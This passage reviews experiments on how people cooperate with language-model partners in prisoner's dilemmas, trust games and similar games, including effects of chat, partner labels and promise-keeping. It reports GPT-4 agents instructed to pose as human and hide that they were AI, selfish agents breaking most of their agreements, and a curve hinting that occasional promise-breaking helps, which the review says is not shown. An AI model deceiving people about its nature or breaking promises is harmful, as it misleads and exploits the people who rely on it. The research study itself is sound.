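In *When Trust Collides*, Guanxuan Jiang and colleagues tested only the effect of what people believed about their partner. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score, secretly played all three partners, which were presented as a human, a "rule-based" bot and a "language model". For the "human" partner, an experimenter posed as the player and passed on the model's choices. Participants were told that expert programmers had designed the rule-based bot to be logical and predictable, and that the language model ran on ChatGPT's software without special training for the game. Players sat in separate glass rooms and weren't allowed to communicate.

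| Partner's label | Human's cooperation rate | 95% range | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 54.0% | 48.9 to 59.1% | 21% longer than with "rule-based" |
| **Language model** | 47.7% | 42.6 to 52.7% | 7% longer than with "rule-based" |
| **Rule-based program** | 47.5% | 42.5 to 52.6% | |

Cooperation rates were almost identical under the two machine labels (p = 0.96). But only 30 people took part, all aged 18 to 29, and most used language models nearly every day. Each played 150 rounds, which makes the individual averages more precise but doesn't make the group more varied. Judging by the published test statistics, the "language model" label could have raised or lowered cooperation by up to about six percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the label, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

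Its evidence for the machine penalty is also weak. People cooperated about 6.5 points more with the supposed human than with either machine, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.029. Neither difference would be statistically significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons.

Men and women may have reacted in opposite ways, even though the overall averages were equal. Men cooperated more with the "language model" (51 per cent) than with the "rule-based" program (42 per cent), while women cooperated less with the "language model" (about 44 per cent) than with the "rule-based" program (53 per cent). The 44 per cent is inferred from the overall averages. The paper gives 42.4 per cent, but this seems to be a copying error, since the same mean and standard deviation appear for men with the "rule-based" program. There were 15 people of each sex, so a larger study should test this pattern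 before anyone relies on it.

The label may also have had different effects early and late in the game. People at first cooperated more with the supposed language model than with the supposed rule-based program, but their cooperation fell sharply after about round 15. In interviews, some said they had defected early against the "rule-based" program to find out how it worked, but they were more careful with the "language model". One participant worried that it "might label me as someone who tends to betray".

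People seem to have taken it more personally when the "language model" defected. When asked to choose between the two machines, 25 of the 30 people said they condemned a betrayal by the language model more. Some said its natural language made its betrayals seem deliberate, although it had not said anything to them in the game. Eighteen considered the rule-based program more reliable. So a language model's reputation may win it some early goodwill but then make its defections hurt cooperation more. If so, a model that kept cooperating might have kept its early lead, but GPT-4 Turbo did not keep cooperating, so we cannot tell.

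### What kind of player is a language model?

Language models can play differently from one another because their moves depend on the version and the instructions they receive, whereas a simple bot's moves follow from its program. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 began ten-round prisoner's dilemmas by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. A programmer could write this strategy, called grim trigger, in a few lines. GPT-4 also played the same way in the last round as in earlier ones, and didn't adjust when the researchers changed the chance of another round.

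People have a good reason to cooperate with such a partner if they know how it plays. Otherwise, defecting even once to test it can ruin the game. People who test a machine early to find its pattern would then do particularly badly, and they would get no warning from a model that can't send messages.

The researchers tried to improve the model's decisions by telling it to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own. They then had 195 people play ten rounds each of two games, some with the ordinary GPT-4 and others with the version that made predictions. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a human or a machine, and nobody could send messages.

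The two games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players prefer different options, but both would rather choose the same option than different ones. They can share the benefits by alternating between the two. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing the option it preferred, even when it could predict that its partner would alternate, but it began to alternate too when given the extra instruction.

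| With the version that made predictions | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **Success as a pair** | Players chose the same option more often | Both players cooperated slightly more often |
| **Participants' scores** | Higher | No detectable change |

A better decision rule can therefore produce more cooperation without any talk. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain was slight and was in mutual cooperation, so it may have come from the model's choices rather than people's. People were also more likely to think the predicting version was human, and that belief may have caused part of the gain.

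The comparison was between two versions of GPT-4, so it doesn't show that either would do better than a well-designed simple bot such as S++, which punishes defection but eventually forgives it. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may play more flexibly.

### When ChatGPT decides for another person

Dvorak and colleagues had ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who kept what it earned. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games online, taking each role once. Players could not message each other and got no feedback between games. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, each person made two choices, one that applied if their partner decided and one that applied if ChatGPT decided for the partner.

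| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma** | 56% | 49% |
| **Cooperate in the stag hunt** | 76% | 70% |
| **Send money in the trust game** | 74% | 62% |
| **Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6** | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| **Amount offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10** | 4.81 | 4.53 |

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, both get nothing. People gave less, trusted less and cooperated less, even though a human would receive the money in every case. All five differences are highly significant.

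People may still have been more generous because a human received ChatGPT's earnings. In the trust game, they returned about 8 per cent less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them than when a human had. In the American trust game described earlier, people were less than half as likely to repay an AI as a human. The two games aren't directly comparable, because Dvorak's participants could choose how much to return while the Americans faced an all-or-nothing choice. But the much smaller drop in Dvorak's game fits the finding by von Schenk and colleagues that people treat a machine more generously when a human gets its earnings.

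Pessimism about ChatGPT seems to explain some of what remained. Participants rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 versus 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). The Americans, by contrast, had expected the AI to cooperate about as often as people and had trusted it as readily as they trusted people.

In the stag hunt, people lost money because of this pessimism. ChatGPT always cooperated, so people would have earned 8 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, yet three in ten defected. A truthful promise from ChatGPT to cooperate could have helped them by correcting their mistaken belief, since they had nothing to gain by exploiting ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, where ChatGPT also always cooperated, the same promise might only have encouraged people to exploit it. Pessimism was more justified in the trust game, because ChatGPT often sent money but returned little.

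Other people expect more of language models. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a laboratory game. In one version, three players each pick a number, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, with ties splitting the prize. If everyone expects the others to think the problem through completely, they all pick zero and split the money. Schneier (2026), in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes the study's finding that people who picked zero against language models cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, their tendency to cooperate. These explanations came from people who picked zero, so they don't conflict with a lower average opinion among Dvorak's participants. They do suggest that what people expect of a language model depends on the person and the task.

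Nearly half of the participants in the study by Dvorak and colleagues had used ChatGPT, but their experience didn't significantly change the penalty. The study also tested a version of ChatGPT tailored to the person it represented, using that person's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. Participants thought this made its decisions somewhat more like the person's, but they treated it no better.

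The penalty did disappear when people didn't know whether ChatGPT had decided for their partner. They then behaved as they did towards a human, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Participants did hand over 41 per cent of their decisions to it when they could do so secretly. Apparently people become less cooperative only when they know that a machine made the decision, not when they merely suspect it.

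People might be able to tell from what a language model says that it isn't human. The researchers showed 647 other people decisions made by ChatGPT and by humans in five games. They generally couldn't tell which were which, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right only 56 per cent of the time. When they could also read the reasons for each decision, they did better than chance in four of the five games, because ChatGPT's reasons were usually more technical. The study used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a newer model might be harder to identify.

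None of these experiments shows that a language model gets much more cooperation than other bots if it can't talk. People cooperated in 49 per cent of prisoner's dilemma decisions when ChatGPT played for their partner, and in 48 per cent with the supposed language model in Jiang's experiment. In the repeated game run by Anwar and Georgalos, they cooperated 49 per cent of the time with a silent GPT-5.2 and 84 per cent when there was a chat before play. The silent algorithm S++ got 46 per cent, and nearly half the people in that group believed it was human. The games had different payoffs and lengths, so these figures don't show which bot gets the most cooperation.

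### Talking before a single round

In the one-shot experiment by Niszczota and colleagues, half of the 192 participants could communicate with their partner before choosing. Each player chose only once, without seeing the other's choice, so a language model couldn't get people to cooperate by playing well. Any difference between the groups with and without communication must therefore come from the communication.

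The researchers report that talk raised the "likelihood" of cooperation by 88 per cent, equally for human and language-model partners. "Likelihood" here more plausibly means the odds, the number of people who cooperate for each one who defects, than the probability. Statistical models of yes-or-no choices commonly give their results as odds. If it meant the probability, no more than 53 per cent of people could have cooperated without talk, since raising a higher rate by 88 per cent would take it above 100 per cent.

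An 88 per cent rise in the odds of cooperation is a smaller rise in the share of people who cooperate. Suppose 60 per cent of people cooperate with a language model without talk. The odds are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by 1.88 gives 2.82, which corresponds to about 74 per cent cooperating, a rise of 14 percentage points. If 72 per cent cooperated with a human without talk, the same increase in odds would bring them to 83 per cent. The gap between the two partners would shrink from 12 points to 9, which is consistent with the finding that talk did not close it.

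On this reading, the effect is somewhat smaller than the average in research on people. An 88 per cent rise in the odds is about 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 in the review by Jin, Spadaro and Balliet. The effect is also far smaller than the 53-point increase from chat in Dvorak and Fehrler's repeated games between humans, where talk could also help players coordinate.

The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people feel no obligation at all to a program. People who cooperated in a single round because of the conversation must have cared about something besides their own earnings, such as keeping their word or returning a favour they expected from the model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these motives, or show whether the model's messages mattered more than people's own.

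The experiment may also have been too small to show that talk helped equally with both kinds of partner. If each person met only one partner, there were about 48 people in each combination of partner and communication. Even if talk multiplied the odds of cooperation three times as much with one kind of partner as with the other, an experiment of that size would miss the difference about half the time. Crandall and colleagues also found similar gains for human and machine partners, but their participants didn't know which they had. In this experiment people evidently did know, since nothing else could have produced a gap between partners in a single round without messages.

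A language model's clearest advantage over a classic bot is that it can hold a conversation. But a simple bot can also talk if someone gives it a list of phrases, as with S#. Neither of the experiments by Niszczota and colleagues compared free conversation with such a list, so they don't show whether a language model's fluency leads to more cooperation than a few well-chosen sentences would.

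## How much does a chat add in a repeated game with a language model?

People who chatted once with GPT-5.2 before each repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated with it in 84 per cent of rounds, compared with 49 per cent for people who couldn't chat with it. Both groups knew that their partner was an AI, so uncertainty about who was talking can't explain the difference. The increase is far larger than the one Niszczota and colleagues found in a single round.

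Anwar and Georgalos published two versions of this study in 2026. The March version covered 126 people, all of whom could chat with the AI. By October the researchers had added 108 people in two further treatments and reversed several of their conclusions about how people treat an AI partner.

### Thirty rounds with an announced AI

Each participant played seven supergames with the payoffs and the 80 per cent chance of another round described at the start. The researchers fixed the length of each supergame in advance, so everyone played 30 rounds in total, but participants didn't know when a supergame would end. They had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing. At the end, they were paid a £5 fee plus 8 pence for each point they had earned in one randomly chosen supergame.

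In three of the treatments, people played with GPT-5.2. They couldn't chat with it in one, could chat once before each supergame in another, and could chat before every round in the third. In the fourth treatment, two people played each other and could chat before every round.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per supergame | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperated, all rounds** | 48.9% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 76.3% |
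| **Person cooperated, first rounds** | 57.7% | 91.5% | 88.9% | 82.8% |
| **Person cooperated, later rounds** | 46.2% | 81.8% | 83.4% | 74.3% |
| **Person cooperated, last three supergames** | 54.8% | 84.0% | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| **Both cooperated, all rounds** | 45.3% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 69.0% |

One chat per supergame raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about nine points. Mutual cooperation rose by about as much, from 45 to 81 per cent. Changes in the bot's own play may have contributed to the doubling with S#, but they are much less of a concern here because GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten supergames in every treatment, including the one without chat. Chat raised the share of supergames in which people opened with cooperation from 58 to 92 per cent.

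In rounds where the person cooperated, GPT-5.2 also cooperated 93 per cent of the time without chat and 97 or 98 per cent of the time with chat. Human partners did so 90 per cent of the time.

So people without chat often defected on a partner that was ready to cooperate. That made money in the one-shot games of Karpus and colleagues, but usually not here, because GPT-5.2 mostly played like tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns on average 45 points less per supergame than constant cooperation, which is worth £3.60 if the computer picks that supergame for payment. Some people may have expected the AI to defect, and others may have seen that it started by cooperating but not realised that it would retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected, and name doing so as the natural next step.

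The effect of chat shrank from about 38 points over the first four supergames to 29 over the last three. That is still large, and the researchers write that the effect does not fade with experience. People who could chat cooperated at a high rate throughout, while cooperation among those who couldn't rose slowly from 46 to 55 per cent. Chatting seems to have given people straight away some of what the others had to learn by playing.

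### Why did more chats add so little?

Chatting before every round added only 0.6 points to the effect of chatting once. Judging by the published standard errors, the true difference could be up to about seven points in either direction, so the extra chats may still have a modest benefit, but one much smaller than the effect of the first chat.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later chats were unnecessary because the AI opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. They contrast this with human pairs, who gained a further 11 points from repeated chat in their reanalysis of Dvorak and Fehrler's data. The contrast may be weaker than it looks, because Dvorak and Fehrler concluded that one chat is enough for high and stable cooperation when players can see each other's choices, as they could here.

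People who could chat every round still defected in 15 per cent of rounds, and GPT-5.2 used the chat to renegotiate. In 19 per cent of the chats, it offered to forgive or start afresh. Typically, it said it would defect in the current round but cooperate again in the next if the person cooperated now. This is close to the one-round punishment that Dvorak and Fehrler described as a workable agreement.

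Chatting every round may have made defection less risky, because a partner who will talk things over is less frightening to test than one who retaliates in silence. The March version estimated that GPT-5.2 followed grim trigger in 43 per cent of cases when it could chat only at the start, and in none when it could chat every round. If later chats also helped pairs recover, the two effects could have roughly cancelled out, but nobody has tested this.

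Another possible explanation is that people didn't use the later chats much. The 54 people whose messages appear in the analysis of this treatment could write to the AI in a total of 1,620 rounds, and they did so in 849. People who had already agreed to cooperate may have had nothing to add.

The first chat also lasted longer for people who could chat only once (three minutes) than for people who could chat every round (two minutes). If the extra minute made the single chat more effective, it would hide a small benefit from the later chats. Otherwise, this is the best controlled comparison in the study, because both groups played in the same laboratory.

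### Who stopped defecting?

An average of 49 per cent could mean that everyone cooperates about half the time, or that half the people always cooperate and the other half never do. To find out which strategies people followed, Anwar and Georgalos used a standard technique called strategy frequency estimation. They took six candidate strategies and counted how many of each person's choices matched each strategy, given what the partner did. They then estimated the mix of strategies and the rate of occasional errors that would make everybody's choices most likely.

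Suppose the partner cooperates in every round except the third. The six strategies would then give the following moves, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Strategy | What it does | Rounds 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Ignores the defection | C C C C C C |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Copies the partner's last move | C C C D C C |
| **Two-round punishment** | Defects twice, then forgives | C C C D D C |
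| **Grim trigger** | Never cooperates again | C C C D D D |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | Repeats a move that paid well, otherwise switches | C C C D D D |
| **Always defect** | Ignores the partner altogether | D D D D D D |

Suppose a person plays C C C D C C, and people make errors 10 per cent of the time. If the person is following tit-for-tat, none of these moves is an error, and the probability of the sequence is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. If the person is following "always cooperate", the fourth move is an error, and the probability is 0.9⁵ × 0.1, or 6 per cent. The sequence is therefore about nine times as likely under tit-for-tat.

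If the partner never defects, the first five strategies all predict six rounds of cooperation, so no statistical method can tell them apart. This is a problem when more than four-fifths of rounds end in mutual cooperation. GPT-5.2 also rarely defected first, so most of the informative moments came after the person had defected. None of the five cooperative strategies calls for that first defection.

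Constant defection is much easier to recognise, because it differs from the other strategies in the first round. An estimated 40 per cent of people always defected without chat, while hardly anyone did with it. The opening moves without chat fit this estimate. If 40 per cent of people never cooperated and everyone else started by cooperating, 60 per cent of opening moves would be cooperative, and 58 per cent were. Chat therefore seems to work mostly by persuading people who would otherwise always defect to cooperate, rather than by making people who already cooperate sometimes do so a little more reliably.

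The findings about people's strategies are less certain. After a single chat, the most common estimated strategy was grim trigger. When people could chat every round, an estimated 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 per cent with a human partner. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with an AI, though they warn that their estimates can't cleanly separate conditional from unconditional cooperation.

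The March estimates, which cover the same conversations with the AI, show how serious that warning is. They also put unconditional cooperation at 40 per cent over all seven supergames when people could chat every round, but at only 12 per cent over the last three, with the other cooperative strategies at about 21 or 22 per cent each. People may have become warier, but their cooperation rate hardly changed, so it is at least as likely that the method divided nearly identical behaviour among the strategies more or less arbitrarily.

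The estimates for GPT-5.2 illustrate this even better. Its estimated use of grim trigger after a single chat was 43 per cent over all supergames but only 10 per cent in the last three. The AI could not have learned to be more forgiving, because each supergame began with a fresh copy of it. The researchers point out that only the people had changed, which changed the situations in which the AI had to choose.

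### What did they write to each other?

To analyse the messages, Anwar and Georgalos wrote a program that looks for set patterns of words. They tested it on messages they hadn't used to develop it. It matched the agreed human label for the speaker's strategy 87 per cent of the time, while the two researchers, working separately, had agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time. The table shows how often each speaker's side of a conversation contained a given kind of statement:

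| | Person to AI, one chat | AI, one chat | Person to AI, every round | AI, every round | Person to person, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commits to a move** | 39% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 45% |
| **Proposes cooperation** | 46% | 52% | 35% | 55% | 20% |
| **Accepts a proposal** | 38% | 67% | 19% | 61% | 18% |
| **Threatens punishment** | 11% | 96% | 2% | 64% | 0% |
| **Asks about the other's plan** | 34% | 5% | 30% | 2% | 17% |
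| **Reasons about payoffs** | 32% | 78% | 14% | 68% | 6% |
| **Social or emotional remarks** | 18% | 9% | 19% | 7% | 9% |

When people chatted with each other, they were brief, almost never spelled out a rule for the whole supergame, and never threatened punishment. They asked more questions when they chatted with GPT-5.2. Before a supergame, GPT-5.2 stated an identifiable rule in 98 per cent of chats, most often some form of tit-for-tat, while people did so in 21 per cent.

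In nearly all its opening chats, GPT-5.2 promised goodwill and threatened retaliation, which is close to the message that should work in theory. Over three-quarters of the chats also explained the payoffs. Because the chats were so similar, it is hard to tell whether people cooperated because they trusted the AI, because they feared it, or because it had explained the game to them. A page of advice from the experimenters could conceivably have achieved some of the same gain. Testing a version of GPT-5.2 that offered only reassurance, or one that explained the payoffs without mentioning its own plans, would help separate these explanations.

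People's own promises are unlikely to explain all of the cooperation. Only 39 per cent committed themselves before the first round, yet 92 per cent cooperated in it. Even if everyone who made a commitment kept it, more than eight in ten of the others must have cooperated too. But some of those others had accepted the AI's proposal, and saying "okay, let's do that" may feel much like making a promise.

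### Promises kept and threats forgotten?

According to the October abstract, participants keep their promises to cooperate but carry out only about half of their threats to punish. The detailed tables show a different result, because the figures behind this claim combine people's messages with the AI's.

When people could chat with the AI every round, one side threatened punishment in 558 conversations. GPT-5.2 made the threat in about 544 of them and the person in about 14. In 108 cases the other side had defected in the round before, so the researchers could check whether the speaker then punished by defecting. The speaker did so half the time. At most 14 of these cases can have involved a human threat, so the finding is mainly that GPT-5.2 didn't always punish after threatening to.

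GPT-5.2 wasn't necessarily bluffing half the time. If it said something like "I'll overlook this one, but next time I'll defect too" and then cooperated, the count could treat that as a threat not carried out, even though GPT-5.2 did what it said.

The evidence on promises has the same weakness. Some speakers offered to cooperate as long as their partner did. If the partner had not just defected, these speakers cooperated 94 per cent of the time after a single chat and 98 per cent of the time when they could chat every round. But the AI made about 418 of the 441 offers in the single-chat group and 510 of the 520 in the group that could chat every round.

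In the single chats, people made about 190 commitments and the AI made about 475. The speaker then defected in 32 cases. Even if people made all 32 of these defections, they cooperated after 83 per cent of their commitments. Among human pairs, cooperation followed 85 per cent of commitments and 78 per cent of messages without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who made a commitment to the AI therefore seem to have kept it in the next round. The study doesn't show that they cooperated because of the commitment, since most people who promised nothing also cooperated.

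### How a new comparison group reversed the conclusions

In March, Anwar and Georgalos, who had no human pairs of their own, compared their participants with the students in Konstanz whom Dvorak and Fehrler had studied. In the last three supergames, Konstanz pairs reached mutual cooperation in 94 per cent of rounds after a single chat and 99 per cent when they could chat every round. People paired with the AI did so in about 82 or 83 per cent of rounds in both treatments. The strategy estimates also showed more cooperation in Konstanz, where 71 per cent of the students who could chat every round were cooperating unconditionally by the end. Anwar and Georgalos concluded that people approached the AI with a "defensive mindset" and didn't come to trust it as they would a cooperative human.

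For the October version, they recruited human pairs who used the same software and had the same accurate view of each other's moves. These pairs cooperated much less than the Konstanz students. People cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human partner over all seven supergames (p = 0.051), and 3 points more in the last three (p = 0.56). The October version no longer mentions a defensive mindset, and it attributes unconditional cooperation to people playing with an AI, whereas the earlier version attributed it to people playing with each other.

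The conclusion about tone changed too. In the March version, the researchers described conversations with the AI as more transactional, with less social and emotional content. In the October version, people made social remarks to the AI about twice as often as to each other. The method may explain part of this change, because the March version used two language models to sort the messages.

The reversal came from replacing one group of humans with another. The behaviour of the people who chatted with the AI had not changed. The 81 and 83 per cent that the March version reported as cooperation with the AI are the October figures for mutual cooperation in the same two treatments.

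The two groups of humans differed more from each other than the AI did from either. With chat before every round, people cooperated in 90 per cent of rounds in Konstanz and 76 per cent in the new sessions. The random errors in the Konstanz game should have made cooperation harder there, so they can't explain the gap. The students or the way the sessions were run may have differed. Two groups of people playing nearly the same game can differ this much for reasons unrelated to AI.

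That matters for the October results as well, because the new sessions took place in a different laboratory. The people who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while the human pairs and the people who played the AI without chat were in Birmingham. Both main comparisons, chat against no chat and AI against human, are therefore also comparisons between Lancaster and Birmingham.

Differences between laboratories probably don't explain the whole effect of chat, since a difference as large as the one between Konstanz and Birmingham would still leave more than 20 of the 35 points. But a difference that large could easily erase the AI's 8-point advantage over a human partner, or turn it into a small machine penalty. Even within a single laboratory, the advantage wouldn't be due purely to the partner's identity, because GPT-5.2 was also more dependable than the human partners. The earlier experiment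 *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* likewise found that people were more willing to cooperate with a cooperative AI than with an uncooperative partner, whether human or AI.

### The missing human pairs

The study had no human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether talk helps more with an AI than with a person, or whether it removed a machine penalty, as Anwar and Georgalos suggest. The only such pairs they can cite are again those in Konstanz, who cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds, whereas people cooperated with the silent AI in 49 per cent. The two figures are hard to compare because of the random errors, but they give no sign of a penalty.

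Research on human pairs gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) works out how likely a further round must be for players to cooperate once they can talk. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier experimental work by Andres, in which a chat before play raised cooperation between people by 48 or 57 points, depending on how much a lone cooperator lost. Both increases exceed the 35 points found with GPT-5.2, but the payoffs were different, and GPT-5.2 already got 49 per cent cooperation without chat, which left less room for improvement.

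Whether chat adds more between people than with the AI depends heavily on how often pairs of people in Birmingham would have cooperated without it, which is unknown. If they had cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds, as in Konstanz, chatting every round would have added 50 percentage points, compared with 36 with the AI. If they had cooperated in 49 per cent, as people did with the silent AI, it would have added only 27.

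## Does a talking bot have to keep its promises?

A bot that often breaks its promises gets less cooperation, but a bot that keeps every promise may not get much either. The talking bots that did well in repeated games, S# and GPT-5.2, usually did what they said, and they also retaliated when people defected. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied bots that could talk but could not retaliate, because nobody met the same partner twice. People often exploited the bots that always kept their word, and cooperated more with bots that occasionally broke it.

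### One language model, three personas

The participants were 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every round. If both players cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other player got 10. Before choosing, each player sent their partner two messages in their own words, and after each round they saw their partner's choice.

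There were eight groups of 144 people. In two groups the partners were other students, and in the other six they were agents run by GPT-4. Four groups were told truthfully on screen whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". The other four were told only that a partner could be either.

The agents had one of three personas, which differed only in a short passage of their instructions:

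| Persona | What the instructions told the agent to care about |
|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | Its own payoff and its partner's, and its partner's feelings; it should help and not compete |
| **Fair** | Its own payoff first, but also fairness and its partner's payoff and feelings |
| **Selfish** | Its own payoff only |

The "fair" agent was therefore not impartial. It resembled a decent person who looks after their own interests first.

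Otherwise, all the agents followed the same steps. Before its first message, an agent compared the possible payoffs, recalled its persona, decided which pair of moves it wanted, and wrote up to 20 words to persuade its partner. Before choosing a move, it reviewed the messages and its results from earlier rounds, considered whether to trust its partner, and recalled its persona again. The instructions did not tell it to cooperate, make a promise or break one, but they did tell every agent to sound human and not to reveal that it was an AI, even when people had already been told on screen.

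### Agreements that people didn't keep

The supplement to an earlier version of the study, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, gives the main results for the four groups that knew what their partners were:

| | Human partner | Fair agent | Cooperative agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People's cooperation, compared with human pairs** | | −4 points | −17 points | −27 points |
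| **Rounds with an agreement to cooperate** | 76% | 88% | 81% | 80% |
| **Agreements the person broke** | 45% | 57% | 68% | 79% |
| **Agreements the agent broke** | | 10% | 0% | 72% |
| **Partner's trustworthiness, from −3 to 3** | −0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −1.4 |
| **Partner's intelligence, from −3 to 3** | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |

The first row gives only differences, but the other published results imply cooperation rates of about 45 per cent with humans, just over 40 with fair agents, just under 30 with cooperative agents and just under 20 with selfish agents.

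Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents overcame the machine penalty, because people cooperated with them about as much as with humans (p = 0.3, d = −0.11). But the data are compatible with people cooperating anywhere from 5 points more to 13 points less with fair agents than with humans, and a 13-point penalty would be as large as many found with silent bots. There is much stronger evidence that people cooperated less with cooperative agents than with humans, by about half a standard deviation. The drop with selfish agents was larger, at nearly one standard deviation.

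*Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), another early version of the study, reports that agents of all three kinds declared an intention to cooperate at least 99 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for people. Selfish agents promised to cooperate about as often as cooperative ones, so people couldn't use a promise to tell the two apart. They had to learn how machines in their group behaved by looking at the results of earlier rounds.

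The groups differed mainly in whether people kept their agreements. People made and kept an agreement in 41 per cent of rounds with humans, 38 per cent with fair agents, 26 per cent with cooperative agents and 17 per cent with selfish ones. These figures are the share of rounds with an agreement multiplied by the share of agreements that people kept. The gaps between them are nearly as large as the gaps in overall cooperation.

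People may have broken agreements with selfish agents because they expected those agents to do the same. That doesn't explain why they broke agreements with cooperative agents, which never broke one and which people rated the most trustworthy of the four kinds of partner. People seem to have believed the cooperative agents and exploited them anyway, as the Americans did with a silent AI in the trust game run by Karpus and colleagues.

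The payoffs make this more puzzling. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 30 − 20q points more than cooperating. After an agreement, defecting therefore earned an extra 10 points with a cooperative agent, about 12 with a fair one and about 24 with a selfish one. Someone who cared a little about their partner's points should have been most willing to cooperate with the cooperative agents, since that meant giving up the fewest points.

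The cooperative agents were still good for people's earnings. Someone playing with an agent that always cooperates gets at least 70 points in every round, while two people playing each other can't average more than 70 each. If only the human's payoff matters, the agent that people exploited was the best partner, even though it did badly at getting people to cooperate.

These comparisons don't show how much talk contributed, because people in all eight groups could exchange messages. Wang and colleagues also had each participant play ten rounds without messages as part of a larger study, half of them before the rounds with talk. They don't report those results, which might have shown whether talk helped the fair agents more than the others. Niszczota and colleagues did compare cooperation with and without talk, in a one-shot experiment. Talk raised cooperation with a language model, but people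 still cooperated more with humans.

### Would it help to break a few promises?

Wang and colleagues plotted each person's cooperation rate against how often the agents that person met had broken their promises. They then fitted a curve, in which x is the share of promises the agents broke and y is the person's cooperation rate:

log(y / (1 − y)) = −0.75 + 2.87x − 9.65x² + 5.96x³

The curve predicts that people will cooperate 32 per cent of the time if the agents keep every promise. The prediction peaks at about 38 per cent when the agents break 18 per cent of their promises, then falls to 16 per cent when they break around 90 per cent.

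These results don't show that a bot should break a promise now and then, because the researchers didn't vary promise-breaking separately from everything else. The cooperative agents broke no promises, the fair agents broke a few and the selfish agents broke most of theirs, so the curve largely reflects differences among the three personas. Their messages also differed, and people rated the cooperative agents' messages as clearer and more courteous than the fair agents'. But people considered the cooperative agents less intelligent, and perceived intelligence was one of the best predictors of cooperation with a machine. People may have cooperated less with an agent that seemed like a pushover, whether or not it ever broke a promise.

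People could also have influenced how often the agents broke their promises. An agent read its partner's messages before deciding whether to trust them, so evasive messages might have prompted it to defect. According to experts who read the fair agents' reasoning, those agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result.

The rise at the start of the curve is also small and uncertain. The test for it (p = 0.02) appears to treat each person's ten choices as independent. But someone who exploits one agent will probably exploit the next, and allowing for this could easily make the rise statistically insignificant.

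The personas differed in the students who played with them as well as in their instructions. With disclosure, the students who played with fair agents were in Xi'an, and the other three groups were in Kunming. In one of the two fair-agent sessions, the average age was 25 and 78 per cent of participants were women, while the average age in the Kunming sessions was between 20 and 22. These differences could partly explain why the fair agents did better than the cooperative ones and why they appeared to do as well as humans.

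These results held up only partly in the groups without disclosure. Fair agents again did about as well as humans, this time with both groups in Xi'an. But people cooperated only 4 points more with fair agents than with cooperative ones, compared with 13 points more under disclosure, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. Not knowing what the partner was is unlikely to explain the change, because people in these groups generally recognised the machines as machines. The advantage of an imperfectly honest agent is therefore much less certain than the disadvantage of a selfish one.

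Even if occasionally breaking a promise did help, a designer couldn't reliably get a bot to do so by asking for a "fair" persona. When the researchers had agents play each other, fair agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more promises than those built on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues say their findings are correlational and call for experiments that can identify causes. One such experiment would keep the persona and messages fixed and have the computer break a randomly chosen share of the promises.

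### Does it matter whether you meet again?

The cooperative agents were at least as reliable as S# and GPT-5.2, yet people cooperated with them much less. One difference is that S# and GPT-5.2 played many rounds with the same person, so they could respond to a defection. In a repeated game, a selfish person loses by always defecting on a partner that plays tit-for-tat, but in a single round tit-for-tat protects a bot no better than unconditional cooperation. Repetition doesn't protect an honest bot that never retaliates, because more rounds only give people more chances to exploit it.

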